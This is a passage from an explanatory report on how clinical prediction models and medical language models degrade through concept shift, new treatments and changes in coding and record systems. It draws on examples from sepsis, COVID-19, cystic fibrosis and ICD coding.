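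In both columns, 7% of patients have sepsis and the model detects 64% of those cases. Specificity falls from 85% to 78%, which a team that tracked only sensitivity and prevalence would miss. Correcting for label shift would change nothing, because the ratio of new to old prevalence odds is 1. Patients whose inputs trigger an alert now have a lower risk of sepsis than before, which is concept shift.

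A virus can itself cause sepsis, a possibility the example has so far excluded. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, examined 431,017 admissions to five Massachusetts hospitals and found sepsis associated with the virus in 28.2% of patients who tested positive for it. At that rate, 42 of the 150 viral patients in the example would have viral sepsis. If they trigger alerts as often as the other viral patients, 25 of the alerts previously counted as false are correct, and the positive predictive value rises to 28%, higher than before the epidemic, although nurses still receive 248 alerts.

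The relevant figure depends on what staff do after an alert. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that many hospitals built their sepsis routines around bacterial infection. An alert that leads mainly to antibiotics is of little use for viral sepsis, even if it correctly identifies the sepsis.

### COVID-19 mortality models from wave to wave

Models built for COVID-19 also faced distribution shift, because the disease and its patients kept changing. Levy and colleagues followed one such model, the Northwell COVID-19 Survival calculator, from March 2020 to spring 2022. It uses age and laboratory results to estimate a patient's chance of surviving 28 days. They trained it on 7,346 patients from 11 hospitals and tested it on 1,889 from a twelfth. Then they applied it unchanged to 25,677 later patients.

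The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.772 at the twelfth hospital to 0.758 in the later patients, but the average gap between predicted and observed risk grew from 4.7 to 11.9 percentage points. Only about 11% of the later patients died, so the typical error was as large as the average risk. EuroSCORE had deteriorated in the same way, but over a decade.

The researchers recalibrated the model whenever the gap in a moving window of 2,000 patients exceeded 3 points. This reduced the average gap to 1.6 points. Adjusting only the intercept, which moves every patient's log odds by the same amount, reduced it to 2.1 points, so most of the error was in the overall level of risk.

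Mortality fell from 16.2% before the delta variant to 9.7% during delta and 8.5% during omicron. Levy and colleagues call the first group "alpha", but it includes patients from March 2020, before that variant appeared. Vaccines and treatments also changed over the same two years, so these percentages do not isolate the effect of a variant.

Much of the fall in mortality came early. At the same New York hospitals, van Klaveren and colleagues found that mortality dropped from 21.0% in March to August 2020 to 10.1% in September to December, before vaccination could have made much difference. A version of the Northwell model built on March data alone predicted 17.3% mortality for the later patients. A Dutch model built on March data predicted 17.1%, but only 10.0% of the patients died. Building the Dutch model on data from the whole first wave and adding the date of admission as an input reduced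 its error to half a percentage point. The same changes left the New York predictions 5.2 points too high, perhaps because the first months there were so unusual.

Other studies agree that ranking held up better than calibration, but they do not all show falling mortality:

- In Barcelona, about 20% of patients died in each of three waves, while the average predicted risk rose from 18.1% to 23.5%, according to *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics* (2026). The AUROC went from 0.84 to 0.79, a difference that could be chance.
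- In Ontario, the 4C score, a British formula for COVID-19 mortality, had AUROCs of 0.81, 0.74 and 0.76 in successive waves, as *External validation of the 4C mortality score among COVID-19 patients* reports.
- In Colombia, the same score predicted too many deaths once hospitals had adopted corticosteroids, especially among high-risk patients. Valderrama-Beltrán, Cuervo-Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of CURB-65, CRB-65, NEWS2, qSOFA, and 4C scores for predicting mortality*, saw no meaningful change in its ranking of 7,973 patients.

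### Evidence from other outbreaks

The problem is older than COVID-19. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated influenza activity from how many people searched for certain terms. Google had fitted it to ordinary flu seasons, and it missed the swine flu epidemic of 2009, which began in spring and probably led people to search differently. According to *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* (Lau, Metcalf and colleagues, 2026), traditional epidemic models are still specific to one pathogen and often struggle to give quick answers in a new outbreak.

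Recent tests give little reassurance that patient-level models would work for a truly new disease. *AI-Enabled Diagnostic Prediction within Electronic Health Records to Enhance Biosurveillance* (2025) describes models that infer infections from hospital records. In a simulated live test, they detected outbreaks up to 23.8 days earlier than the comparison methods. They were more accurate for diseases with more confirmed cases to train on, but a new disease has no such cases at first. Measles is a known disease that keeps returning, yet none of the image-based diagnostic tools reviewed in *Bridging Traditional Modeling and Artificial Intelligence in Measles Epidemiology* (2026) had worked reliably across different patients, skin tones and imaging conditions.

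Confirmed diagnoses, which a model needs as training labels, can arrive slowly in a new outbreak, as they did in the Bundibugyo outbreak of 2026. By 9 August the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 4,381 confirmed cases and 2,011 confirmed deaths, according to *Ebola Virus Disease in the Era of One Health and Global Preparedness* (2026). Akem and Oben (2026), in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, reconstructed the first weeks from official reports. They did not test a clinical model, but their figures show what data its developers would have had. Laboratories first detected the virus 20 days after the earliest known symptoms. On 27 May the country had 125 confirmed cases and 906 suspected ones, and 126 of 774 samples were still awaiting tests. A model trained on the confirmed cases would have learned patterns that reflected access to testing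 as well as the disease.

### The first days, without labelled cases

A team cannot measure a model's accuracy on the new disease until test results and outcomes arrive, but it can count alerts. It should divide the count by the number of patients in hospital, because a fall in patient numbers can hide a rise in the alert rate. In the 24 hospitals, one week before the share of patients with alerts reached 21%, it was already 15%, while the raw count was only 9% above its earlier level. Software can also monitor the model's inputs, as researchers in Toronto did with data from the COVID-19 period. Nurses and doctors also need an easy way to report alerts that make no sense, since such reports prompted the pause at Michigan.

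Chart review gives a first rough estimate of the share of alerts that are correct. If reviewers at the invented hospital judge 50 alerts and find 9 correct, the estimate is 18%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 31%, which includes the old value of 25%. If they find 36 correct out of 200, the estimate is still 18%, but the interval runs from about 13% to 24%, which excludes the old value. The reviewers have to agree beforehand on whether an alert for viral sepsis counts as correct.

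The team can then pause the alerts, ideally under rules agreed before the epidemic. In the example, this spares staff 203 false alerts but loses 45 correct ones, so they need another way to look for sepsis. The model can keep running silently so that its scores can be analysed later. The team could instead switch off alerts only for patients who test positive for the virus. That leaves 158 alerts, of which 28% are correct, but staff would get no alert for bacterial sepsis in patients who had both infections. It also requires a test. *Beyond Ebola Virus in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak* (2026) records that the World Health Organization listed its first molecular test for Bundibugyo on 2 July 2026, seven weeks after the outbreak was officially declared.

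A written screening rule can identify patients with a new disease before a model has been trained to do so, because hospitals can change the rule the day they learn of an outbreak. The *HCID Travel and Symptom Screening Guide* from NETEC, a US training centre for dangerous infections, tells staff to check symptoms together with travel or exposure history, isolate anyone who meets the criteria and inform the right people.

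Hou and colleagues built something similar into an imaging model. It learns to recognise 40 visual findings on liver scans, and experts define each disease as a combination of them, so they can add a disease without retraining the model. To test this, the researchers removed every scan showing a given disease from the training data and then tested the model on that disease. It detected the disease better than models that match images to disease names. Someone must still know what the new disease looks like, and the model must already recognise the findings involved.

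Before anyone has identified a new disease, software can search for unusual groups of patients. *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing for Infectious Disease* (2026) describes a system that compares the complaints recorded in emergency departments with familiar patterns and picks out clusters that do not match. Its developers tested it on more than 28 million past visits to 53 New York City hospitals. A cluster only identifies patients to investigate, but testing those patients may supply the first labelled cases.

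The team should record the date of every case of a new disease and be cautious about training models on the earliest ones. The March 2020 data included many COVID-19 deaths, but by autumn the models fitted to that month alone were predicting about 17 deaths per 100 patients, when the actual number was 10.

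## New drugs and changes in standard treatment

In Colombia, a COVID-19 score began to predict too many deaths after hospitals adopted corticosteroids. Any risk model can go out of date this way, because it learns how often patients died or fell ill under the treatments of its training period, even if its formula doesn't include treatment. When a better drug arrives, a locked model keeps predicting the old outcomes.

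### The arithmetic of a better drug

In an invented example, a model predicts a 20% risk of death for each of 1,000 patients. A new drug halves the risk, and 80% of the patients get it. Of the 800 treated patients, 80 die, and of the 200 untreated patients, 40 die. Observed mortality is 12%, or 0.6 of what the model predicted. In general,

observed ÷ predicted = 1 − c · (1 − r)

where c is the share of patients who get the drug and r is their risk on it divided by their risk without it. The ratio falls as the drug spreads. It is 0.9 when 20% of patients take the drug and 0.75 when half do, so a team that recalibrates midway will have to do it again.

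Multiplying every prediction by 0.6 gives the right total number of deaths but the wrong risk for each patient. The model now predicts a risk of 12%, while the actual risk is 10% for treated patients and 20% for untreated patients. The model needs the treatment as an input to distinguish between them. Even then, it can learn to associate a new drug with a higher risk, because doctors often give new drugs to the sickest patients first.

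If a new drug cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion and reaches high-risk and low-risk patients equally, their order stays the same, so the model's calibration suffers but its AUROC hardly changes. A drug that works in only some patients can damage the ranking too. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk of death for 500 patients with one form of a disease and 10% for 500 with another. A new drug then cuts the first group's risk to 6% and does nothing for the second. The model still ranks the first group higher, although its risk is now lower, and the AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.43, which is worse than chance. Deaths are now 40% of the number predicted, but multiplying every prediction by 0.4 would give risks of 12% and 4%, when the true risks are 6% and 10%.

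Both examples are concept shift. A new drug can also change a model's inputs, and then the result may be quite different.

### A cystic fibrosis model over two decades

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease in which a faulty protein, CFTR, leads to lung infections and gradual loss of lung function. In 2001 researchers published a model that predicts five-year survival, built from US registry data on patients followed from 1993 to 1997. *Evaluation of a five-year predicted survival model for cystic fibrosis* (Liou, Kartsonaki and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the model still worked after two decades of new treatments.

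The model is a logistic regression with nine inputs: age, sex, lung function, weight for age, pancreatic function, diabetes, two kinds of bacterial infection and the number of flare-ups in the past year. Lung function is the volume of air a patient can blow out in one second, as a percentage of the value expected for a healthy person. Each extra percentage point lowers the odds of death by about 4%, and each flare-up raises them by 59%.

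Liou and colleagues applied the original formula to four later groups of patients aged six or over, excluding lung transplant recipients. For each group, they estimated the correction needed to the predicted log odds of death. A correction of 0 means the predicted overall level of risk is right, and a positive correction means the predictions are too low.

| Follow-up | Patients | Died within five years | Median lung function | With diabetes | Correction to log odds |
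|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1998 | 9,757 | 13.2% | 75% | 7.0% | +0.52 |
| 1999–2004 | 13,073 | 10.0% | 86% | 9.5% | +0.61 |
| 2005–2010 | 15,043 | 7.5% | 88% | 14.6% | +0.53 |
| 2011–2016 | 17,635 | 7.3% | 91% | 21.1% | +0.54 |

The predictions were too low, even though mortality fell by almost half, which alone would suggest they were far too high. A correction of 0.54 multiplies the odds by 1.7, so a patient in the last group whom the model put at 5% had a risk of about 8%. Discrimination stayed high, with a C-index (here the same as the AUROC) of 0.87 to 0.91, and the calibration slopes were close to 1.

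The improvements showed up in the model's inputs, so it did not overestimate risk. Patients in the later groups had better lungs, weighed more for their age and had fewer flare-ups, and the model therefore gave them lower risks. Among its measures of health, only diabetes worsened. When Liou and colleagues refitted the model to each group, the weights on the inputs changed little. Patients with the same measurements had roughly the same prospects in 2011 as in 1993, so most of the change was covariate shift.

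It is less clear why the predictions were too low, but changes in how the data were put together probably explain more of the error than new treatments do. The correction needed to the model's intercept was already 0.52 in the 1993–1998 group, which covers nearly the same years as the training data, and it hardly changed afterwards. By then the registry had cleaned its records, and the researchers had moved the start of follow-up from 1 January to each patient's first visit of the year. Liou and colleagues instead blame the exclusion of transplant patients for making the original model too optimistic, but the later groups also excluded them, and putting them back made little difference. Adding the correction to the intercept repaired the calibration.

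### After the CFTR modulators

Those data end before the largest change in treatment, the arrival of CFTR modulators, which make the faulty protein work better. The first, ivacaftor, won US approval in January 2012 but suited only 4% to 5% of patients. The triple combination sold as Trikafta followed in October 2019, and about 90% of patients were eligible. Grover, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Cystic Fibrosis Mortality Trends 1999–2024*, counted 430 US deaths from cystic fibrosis in 2018, 372 in 2019, 269 in 2020 and 226 in 2024. These counts cannot show how much of the fall was due to modulators, because death certificates do not record which drugs patients took, and people with the disease also shielded themselves from infection during the pandemic. But deaths stayed low after 2020, and Grover and colleagues cite studies of individual patients in which those who started a modulator had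 a 66% lower hazard of death.

The 2001 model can reflect some of this benefit. In trials of patients aged 12 or over, ivacaftor raised lung function by 10.5 points and the weight score by 0.33. Entering those gains into the model lowers the predicted odds of death by about 41%, before counting any reduction in flare-ups. This works only if the measurements were taken after the drug took effect. With measurements from the month before treatment, the model predicts the risk of a patient who never gets the drug.

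McGarry, Bhaiwala and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration and validation of modeled 5-year survival predictions*, tested the idea with a simulation that combined a survival curve for untreated patients with a version of the same 2001 model. The simulation represented ivacaftor only through its effects on lung function, flare-ups and weight. At first it predicted 17% five-year mortality without the drug, but 6.0% of comparable registry patients had died. The researchers stopped adjusting for each patient's condition at the start and raised the curve's median survival from 39.7 to 45 years, which lowered the prediction to 6.4%. That agreement is weak evidence, since they had tuned the simulation to reach it. The tuned simulation's prediction for patients on ivacaftor is a better test. It predicted 3.4% mortality, against 3.1% observed. Several of the researchers worked for the drug's manufacturer,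 and the result covers five years of one modulator.

Decisions about lung transplants have become harder. Shapiro's *Lung transplants for CF on decline since Trikafta* describes a study in which people with cystic fibrosis made up 9% to 13% of US lung transplants before the drug and 1% in 2022, when only 39 had a first transplant. Among patients with advanced lung disease, the share who died without a transplant fell from 10.7% in 2011 to 2.5% in 2022. But 71% of those who died without a transplant in 2022 had a prescription for Trikafta, and the researchers worried that the drug's general success was leading doctors to refer some patients too late or not at all. A model that predicts "transplant or death" would be hard to interpret across this period, because fewer transplants can mean healthier lungs or missed referrals.

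Newer models take the drug as an input. *Predicting lung function decline in cystic fibrosis* (2024) describes one built on 2003 to 2018 records from 867 patients who started ivacaftor. It estimated that the drug added 4.9 points of lung function, and it predicted sharp drops with an AUROC of 0.83 in patients not used in training. In the same study, such drops were as common after patients started the drug as before, so treated patients still need monitoring. The model covers one mutation and one drug, and would need testing again in patients on Trikafta.

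### Statins and the risk a doctor needs

Finlayson and colleagues use statins, which lower cholesterol, as their checklist's example of a treatment that makes risk models inaccurate. Cardiovascular scores typically estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over ten years, and the older scores were developed using data from people followed when few took statins. If many people in a later population start statins after their scores are calculated, fewer of them will have heart attacks than the scores predicted.

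A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one, so a score that predicts untreated risk can still be correct when statin use lowers the observed risk. Suppose that in a hypothetical population the untreated ten-year risk is 10%, statins cut it by a quarter, and 40% of people take them throughout. The observed risk is then 9%, or 0.9 times the predicted risk. If a team multiplies every score by 0.9 to match, someone with a true untreated risk of 8% gets a score of 7.2%. If doctors prescribe statins from 7.5% upwards, that person won't be prescribed one, because the adjusted score reflects other people's statin use.

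Before recalibrating a model, a team therefore has to decide which treatment its predictions should assume. For a decision about a transplant in cystic fibrosis, the team needs the patient's risk on the best available drugs but without a transplant. For a decision about statins, it needs the risk without a statin, and it has to account for patients who started one during follow-up, including those who did so because of their risk score. Patients can also have fewer heart attacks than predicted for other reasons, such as less smoking, so the size of the gap does not measure the effect of statins.

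### Outdated advice from language models

A language model can also recommend outdated treatments, because it learns from text written over many years, in which an old recommendation may appear more often than its replacement. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, searched the public training text of the model OLMo for the titles of systematic reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials. Titles of older reviews tended to appear more often.

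Eight models also answered 512 questions on which Cochrane's verdict had changed, judging whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. Between 32% and 41% of the answers matched the outdated verdict. Random guessing among the three options would match it a third of the time, so these rates are weaker evidence of outdated knowledge than they seem.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outdated knowledge from guesswork. Each of its 721 questions offered the current guideline's advice, the previous guideline's advice, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time, the outdated advice 15.1% and a wrong answer 2.9%. If its errors had been guesses, it would have chosen the two wrong answers more often than the single outdated one. Accuracy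 declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the date when a model's training data ended. A model may therefore be unreliable even on guidelines published before that date.

A language model that is good at recognising current medical advice may still be poor at rejecting outdated advice. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on recommendations altered to look outdated. GPT-4o scored 0.395 for rejecting them, while the much smaller Ministral-8B scored 0.80, ahead of models that were better at endorsing current advice.

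### Whether current documents correct the advice

The obvious remedy is to give the model the current guideline when it answers. Software often does this by searching a collection of documents and adding the relevant passages to the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. How much this helps depends on whether a person or the software finds the guideline.

In the most favourable test, the researchers gave the model the new guideline themselves, whereas other tests relied on software to find it. Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, wrote five hepatitis B cases for which the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines gave different advice. One patient, for instance, had a viral load of 3,000 units per millilitre, and the treatment threshold had fallen from 20,000 to 2,000.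 The researchers questioned GPT-4 days after the new guideline came out, with and without the full document attached, and seven physicians rated the answers.

| Test | Help given | Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siepmann and colleagues, GPT-4 | Whole guideline attached | Ratings that found the advice in line with the new guideline | 51% | 91% |
| Guan and colleagues, GPT-5 | ToolUniverse search tools | Current advice chosen | 79.7% | 85.3% |
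| Guan and colleagues, GPT-5 | Biomni research agent | Current advice chosen | 79.7% | 76.6% |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Two retrieval methods | Cancers staged correctly | 57.6% | 59.6% and 60.0% |

The gain in the first row is large but comes from only five cases. In one failure that Guan and colleagues describe, the software found the right guideline, but a web search added documents that conflicted with it, and the model answered wrongly.

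The last row comes from *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026), which tested a small model on 1,992 cancer cases. Retrieval also lowered the model's score on a general clinical test from 0.247 to 0.177 with one method and 0.195 with the other. Further training on questions written from current guidelines did better, raising staging accuracy to 64.8% and the general score to 0.263. Larger models may make better use of retrieved text. The researchers work for a company that develops medical AI.

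A model can apply a change incompletely even when it is given the right passage. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changes. For each change, they gave the models the old recommendation, evidence from the guideline that replaced it and an instruction to update the advice. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of its answers and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but it included every important part of the change in only 77.9%. For example, an answer might include the new drug but omit which patients qualify for it.

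Two physicians checked 300 answers and judged 144 of them incomplete and 61 of those also clinically wrong. Telling a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to put the new evidence first raised its share of correct answers from 80.2% to 82.6%, but hardly changed the share that were complete. Its answers were most often complete when a guideline had simply removed a recommendation (72.0%) and least often when one recommendation had replaced another (41.1%). GPT-5 extracted the changes in recommendations and graded the answers, and the physicians' check broadly supports its grades. Zeng and colleagues did not test drug safety notices or regulators' decisions, so the study provides little evidence about drugs withdrawn from the market.

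The document collection can itself go out of date. Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, gave German patients ten chatbots, each limited to the latest valid national guideline for one rheumatic disease. Users rated 2,671 of the 6,291 answers and liked 93% of those. But such a chatbot has no source for drug approvals newer than its guideline. One user commented that the drugs Rinvoq and Xeljanz are approved for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, which may mean that an answer had missed these approvals.

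### Matching each change to the models it affects

Guidelines are updated too slowly to be the only signal that treatment has changed. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes a German-language lymphoma guideline whose 2021 version stayed in force until October 2025, although work on the revision had begun in February 2024. A monitoring team should also follow regulators' approvals, withdrawals and safety notices, and the decisions of its own hospital's pharmacy committee. Dispensing records show when local patients start a drug, which may be long after its approval.

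The team needs a register to connect this news to its models. For each risk model, the register lists the outcome, the years of the training data, the standard treatments in those years and the treatment the prediction should assume. For each language model, it lists the guidelines in the document collection and their versions. A pharmacist or specialist can then review each change and mark the entries it affects.

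| Change | What to check | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Trikafta | Cystic fibrosis survival and transplant models | Risks too high when the measurements predate treatment |
| Wider use of statins | Cardiovascular scores | Fewer events than predicted, which invites a mistaken recalibration |
| New hepatitis B guideline | Chatbots and any alert with a built-in treatment threshold | Advice that still uses the old viral-load limit |
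| Approval of an existing drug for another disease | Chatbots limited to a guideline | Answers that leave out the new use until a revised guideline appears |

The same review should cover treatment software, since a drug such as semaglutide can change how much insulin a pump needs to give.

The formula for observed and predicted deaths helps the team decide which changes are urgent. Ivacaftor roughly halved mortality, but at most 5% of patients were eligible. Even if all of them had started it just after their measurements, deaths would have been about 98% of the number predicted, a difference too small for any team to notice. For Trikafta, with 90% of patients eligible and a 66% lower hazard of death, the same calculation gives about 40%. This is a rough worst case, because not everyone eligible takes the drug and new measurements soon reflect its benefits, but it justifies checking the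 survival model when the first prescriptions appear.

For a chatbot, the team can write a few questions whose correct answers have just changed, and ask them before and after replacing the document. Some questions should cover patients just inside and just outside the new criteria, since a model may name the new treatment correctly and still recommend it for the wrong people. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, a 2026 review, likewise recommends version control and performance tests after guideline updates before such systems support live decisions.

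## Changes in records, codes and measurements

Documentation drift is a change in how staff record, code or measure care that alters a model's inputs or labels without a matching change in the patients. It can cause errors even when patients and treatments stay the same, for example after a laboratory buys a different test, coders adopt a new list of codes or a hospital replaces its software.

### From the patient to the model

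Suppose a patient has 126 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood. That information goes through five steps before a model uses it, and a change at any step can alter the model's input.

| Step | What it produces | What can change | Effect on the model's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A reading from an analyser | A new test kit that reads higher | The patient looks sicker |
| Entry | The result, with a unit and a time | Results arrive in mmol/L, so 126 becomes 7.0 | Blood sugar looks dangerously low |
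| Code | A diagnosis code for diabetes | A new code list, coding rule or payment | More or fewer patients count as diabetic |
| Database field | An item number for the result | A new record system with new numbers | The result looks missing |
| Model input | The last result, its age and a flag for missing data | A new rule for filling gaps | The same record gives a different input |

Software usually fills in a missing result with the patient's previous one or an average, so the model still returns a believable risk estimate and staff get no error message. Different causes can also produce the same change in the data. If glucose results become rarer, doctors may be ordering fewer tests, or the connection to one laboratory may have failed.

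### A new test kit at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider, uses a model to predict which chronically ill patients will need a hospital stay in the next year, so that nurses can follow up with those at highest risk. One of its 48 inputs is the patient's last result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. Clalit trained the model on data from January 2018 to January 2019. In March 2023 it switched all LDH testing to a new kit. Software monitoring the model's inputs detected a shift in LDH in mid-2023, and an investigation traced the shift to the kit (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025, *A global log for medical AI*).

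The switch was sudden, but the input drifted over the next 18 months, as expected if it holds each patient's last result, because patients keep their old value until their next test. For example, if a new kit read 15% higher and a random tenth of patients were tested each month, only 27% of patients would have a result from the new kit after three months, and the average input would have risen by about 4%. A chart of new results by test date would show the full 15% rise in the first month.

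To estimate the damage, Noori and colleagues ran the model on past data every three months from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. By 18 months, the uncorrected LDH values would have moved the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 point for about 1%. These small changes could matter to a patient close to a cut-off for follow-up, but the researchers did not examine whether anyone would have missed a visit or gone into hospital as a result. The same error in a more influential input would do more harm.

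The case illustrates a proposal for MedLog, a standard format for recording every use of a medical AI model. Each record has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model and its version, the user, the target (usually a patient), the inputs, internal artifacts such as retrieved documents, the outputs, the outcomes and the user's feedback. Clalit found the LDH shift with its own monitoring, so the case supports monitoring inputs but doesn't test MedLog. A log would still help an investigator because it can preserve the values a model received, even if the hospital later remaps its database. It is less reliable for outcomes, which may occur months later or be recorded at another institution.

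Noori and colleagues tested MedLog at four other sites. At the University Hospital of Bern, it exposed a fault in BEACON, a model that warns of organ failure in intensive care. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average risk score dropped from 0.18 when the last laboratory result was under 2 hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. Doctors test more often when they are worried about a patient, so the model had apparently learned to treat an old result as a sign of safety. An earlier check had found only a minor effect, but it had excluded time points with missing lactate or blood-pressure measurements, where the problem is worst. If such a ward began testing less often to save money, its risk scores would fall even though its patients were no healthier.

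### From ICD-9 to ICD-10

Many models take diagnosis codes as inputs. On 1 October 2015, the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which has about five times as many diagnosis codes. Official tables translate between the two, but *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (Lee, Yin and Zhang, 2023) cites an analysis in which 27% of the diagnosis codes had convoluted mappings and 3% had none.

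Lee, Yin and Zhang studied insurance claims from 1.18 million Americans with coronary artery disease. They translated the old codes into new ones and kept only the first three characters of each, which removes most differences in detail. They trained a model on patients up to the end of 2013 to predict heart failure or stroke, and tracked its AUROC monthly. The AUROC declined gradually, then rapidly from October to December 2015. Some codes, including the one for chronic ischaemic heart disease, became about twice as frequent or more after the switch to the new codes. A chronic disease does not become twice as common that quickly, so most of the increase must come from coding.

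The same switch affected the outcomes, because insurance claims identify heart failure and stroke by their codes. The fall in AUROC may therefore reflect a change in what counted as heart failure as well as a change in the inputs.

Lee and colleagues tried to repair the damage by weighting earlier patients so that their codes resembled those from the first three months after the switch. The gains were small. For predictions of heart failure a year ahead, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when most of the top-ranked patients are real cases, rose from 0.578 to 0.596 for one type of model and from 0.593 to 0.597 for another. Chance gives 0.5, because half of the patients were cases. If a code now covers different patients than before, someone has to correct its mapping instead.

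Converting a hospital's data to a common research format introduces new errors. *External validation of existing dementia prediction models on observational health data* gives this as a possible reason why published models performed differently when researchers rebuilt them. It also warns that a change in regulations can make drug or procedure records appear or disappear from one day to the next.

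### When the outcome label changes

Sepsis shows how payment can alter the labels that developers use to train and judge a model. The jump in severe sepsis diagnoses after Medicare changed its codes and payment groups is one example, and other evidence points the same way:

- At one hospital, coded sepsis rose by 9.7% a year, as *Temporal trends in the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, sepsis, and medical coding* reports. Signs of body-wide inflammation did not increase, and the rate of bacteria in the blood fell by 6.3% a year. Over the same period, staff recorded 16.6% more diagnosis codes per admission each year.
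- *Use of explicit ICD9-CM codes to identify adult severe sepsis* compared two ways of counting cases. From 2006 to 2011, cases with an explicit code for severe sepsis or septic shock rose by 128%, from 13,156 to 30,026. Cases identified only by a combination of other codes rose by 32%.
- In Australia, coded sepsis rose most sharply between 2015 and 2017, when the country revised its coding standard for the disease, according to *Sepsis-coded hospitalisations and associated costs in Australia*.

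Some of these increases may be real, since populations are ageing and more people take drugs that suppress immunity. The first study gives the most persuasive evidence about coding because it also tracked clinical signs, but it covers a single hospital. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* argues that better recording of organ failure can distort the combination method too.

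Hospitals still have a financial incentive to diagnose sepsis broadly. The US health department's inspector general announced a study of whether hospitals were taking advantage of a broad definition of sepsis that pays them more (HHS-OIG, *Medicare Inpatient Hospital Billing for Sepsis*, 2024). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Medicare was still applying the broader definition, Sepsis-2, in April 2026, while many other insurers had adopted the narrower Sepsis-3. Two similar patients may therefore get different labels because they have different insurers.

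The effect on a model depends on which patients gain the code. If p is a patient's true risk of sepsis, s the share of sepsis cases that coders label as sepsis, and f the share of other patients to whom they give the same label, then

coded risk = s · p + f · (1 − p)

In a hypothetical hospital, 50 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis each year. At first, coders record sepsis for 45 of those 50 and for no one else. After a change in payment, they record it for 48 of the 50 and also for 42 of the 950 patients without sepsis. Coded cases double from 45 to 90, although sepsis is no more common.

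| Patient's true risk | Coded risk before | Coded risk after | Old prediction doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 23% | 36% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 5.3% | 1.8% |

A model that matched the old labels now appears to predict only half of the cases. If the team doubles every prediction to restore the total, the first patient's predicted risk is nearly twice the true risk. If the team retrains the model on the new labels, the second patient's predicted risk is five times too high. The formula assumes that coders are equally likely to add the sepsis code to any patient without sepsis. They would probably add it mostly to patients with infections, which could also change how a retrained model ranks patients.

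Models often use past diagnoses as inputs, so a sepsis code that becomes more common can corrupt the label of one model and an input of another.

Language models are also beginning to extract sepsis information. At the University of California San Diego, Noori and colleagues recorded the answers of a model that fills in a sepsis quality report from patients' charts. When the model was asked the same question repeatedly about the same patient, its answers agreed 95.4% of the time overall, but only 88.4% of the time on whether the patient had severe sepsis. These figures don't measure accuracy. A hospital that replaced human reviewers with such a model could change its sepsis labels even if its definition of sepsis stayed the same.

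### Replacing the record system

New hospital software can change almost every field at once. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of such a change at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where the intensive care units moved from CareVue to MetaVision in 2008. The item number for heart rate, for instance, changed from 211 to 220045.

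The researchers used the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 stays to predict death in intensive care. For each year from 2003, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year. One version of the models had a separate input for each of 181 item numbers. When the software changed, the old heart-rate input became empty and the new one had no past data for a model to learn from. In the other version, clinical experts had grouped the items into 68 concepts, so both heart-rate items fed one input.

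| Type of model | Largest fall in AUROC, separate items | Largest fall in AUROC, grouped items |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for time series) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network that handles missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Grouping removed most of the loss for three of the four models, so the new item numbers were probably the main cause. With yearly retraining but no grouping, only GRU-D began to recover, and it needed about two years of new data. Automatic grouping based on the items' written descriptions helped some models but not the random forest or the LSTM.

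Nestor and colleagues also showed that a common test, which mixes all years and splits the patients at random, hides the problem. The random forest with separate items had an AUROC of 0.82 on this test but averaged 0.76 over the yearly tests.

The experiment covers one change at one hospital, where nobody had reconnected the model to the new fields. A hospital that plans ahead should do better. When Bern adopted a new data system in 2024, the BEACON team wrote a new mapping, tested the model on past patients from the new system, and did a short silent run before using the model in a trial.

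### Notes drafted by AI scribes

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In a Spanish outpatient network, the share of consultations with a scribe rose from 2.7% to about 31% in the 16 months to December 2025, according to *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care*. This adoption changes the text that other models take as input.

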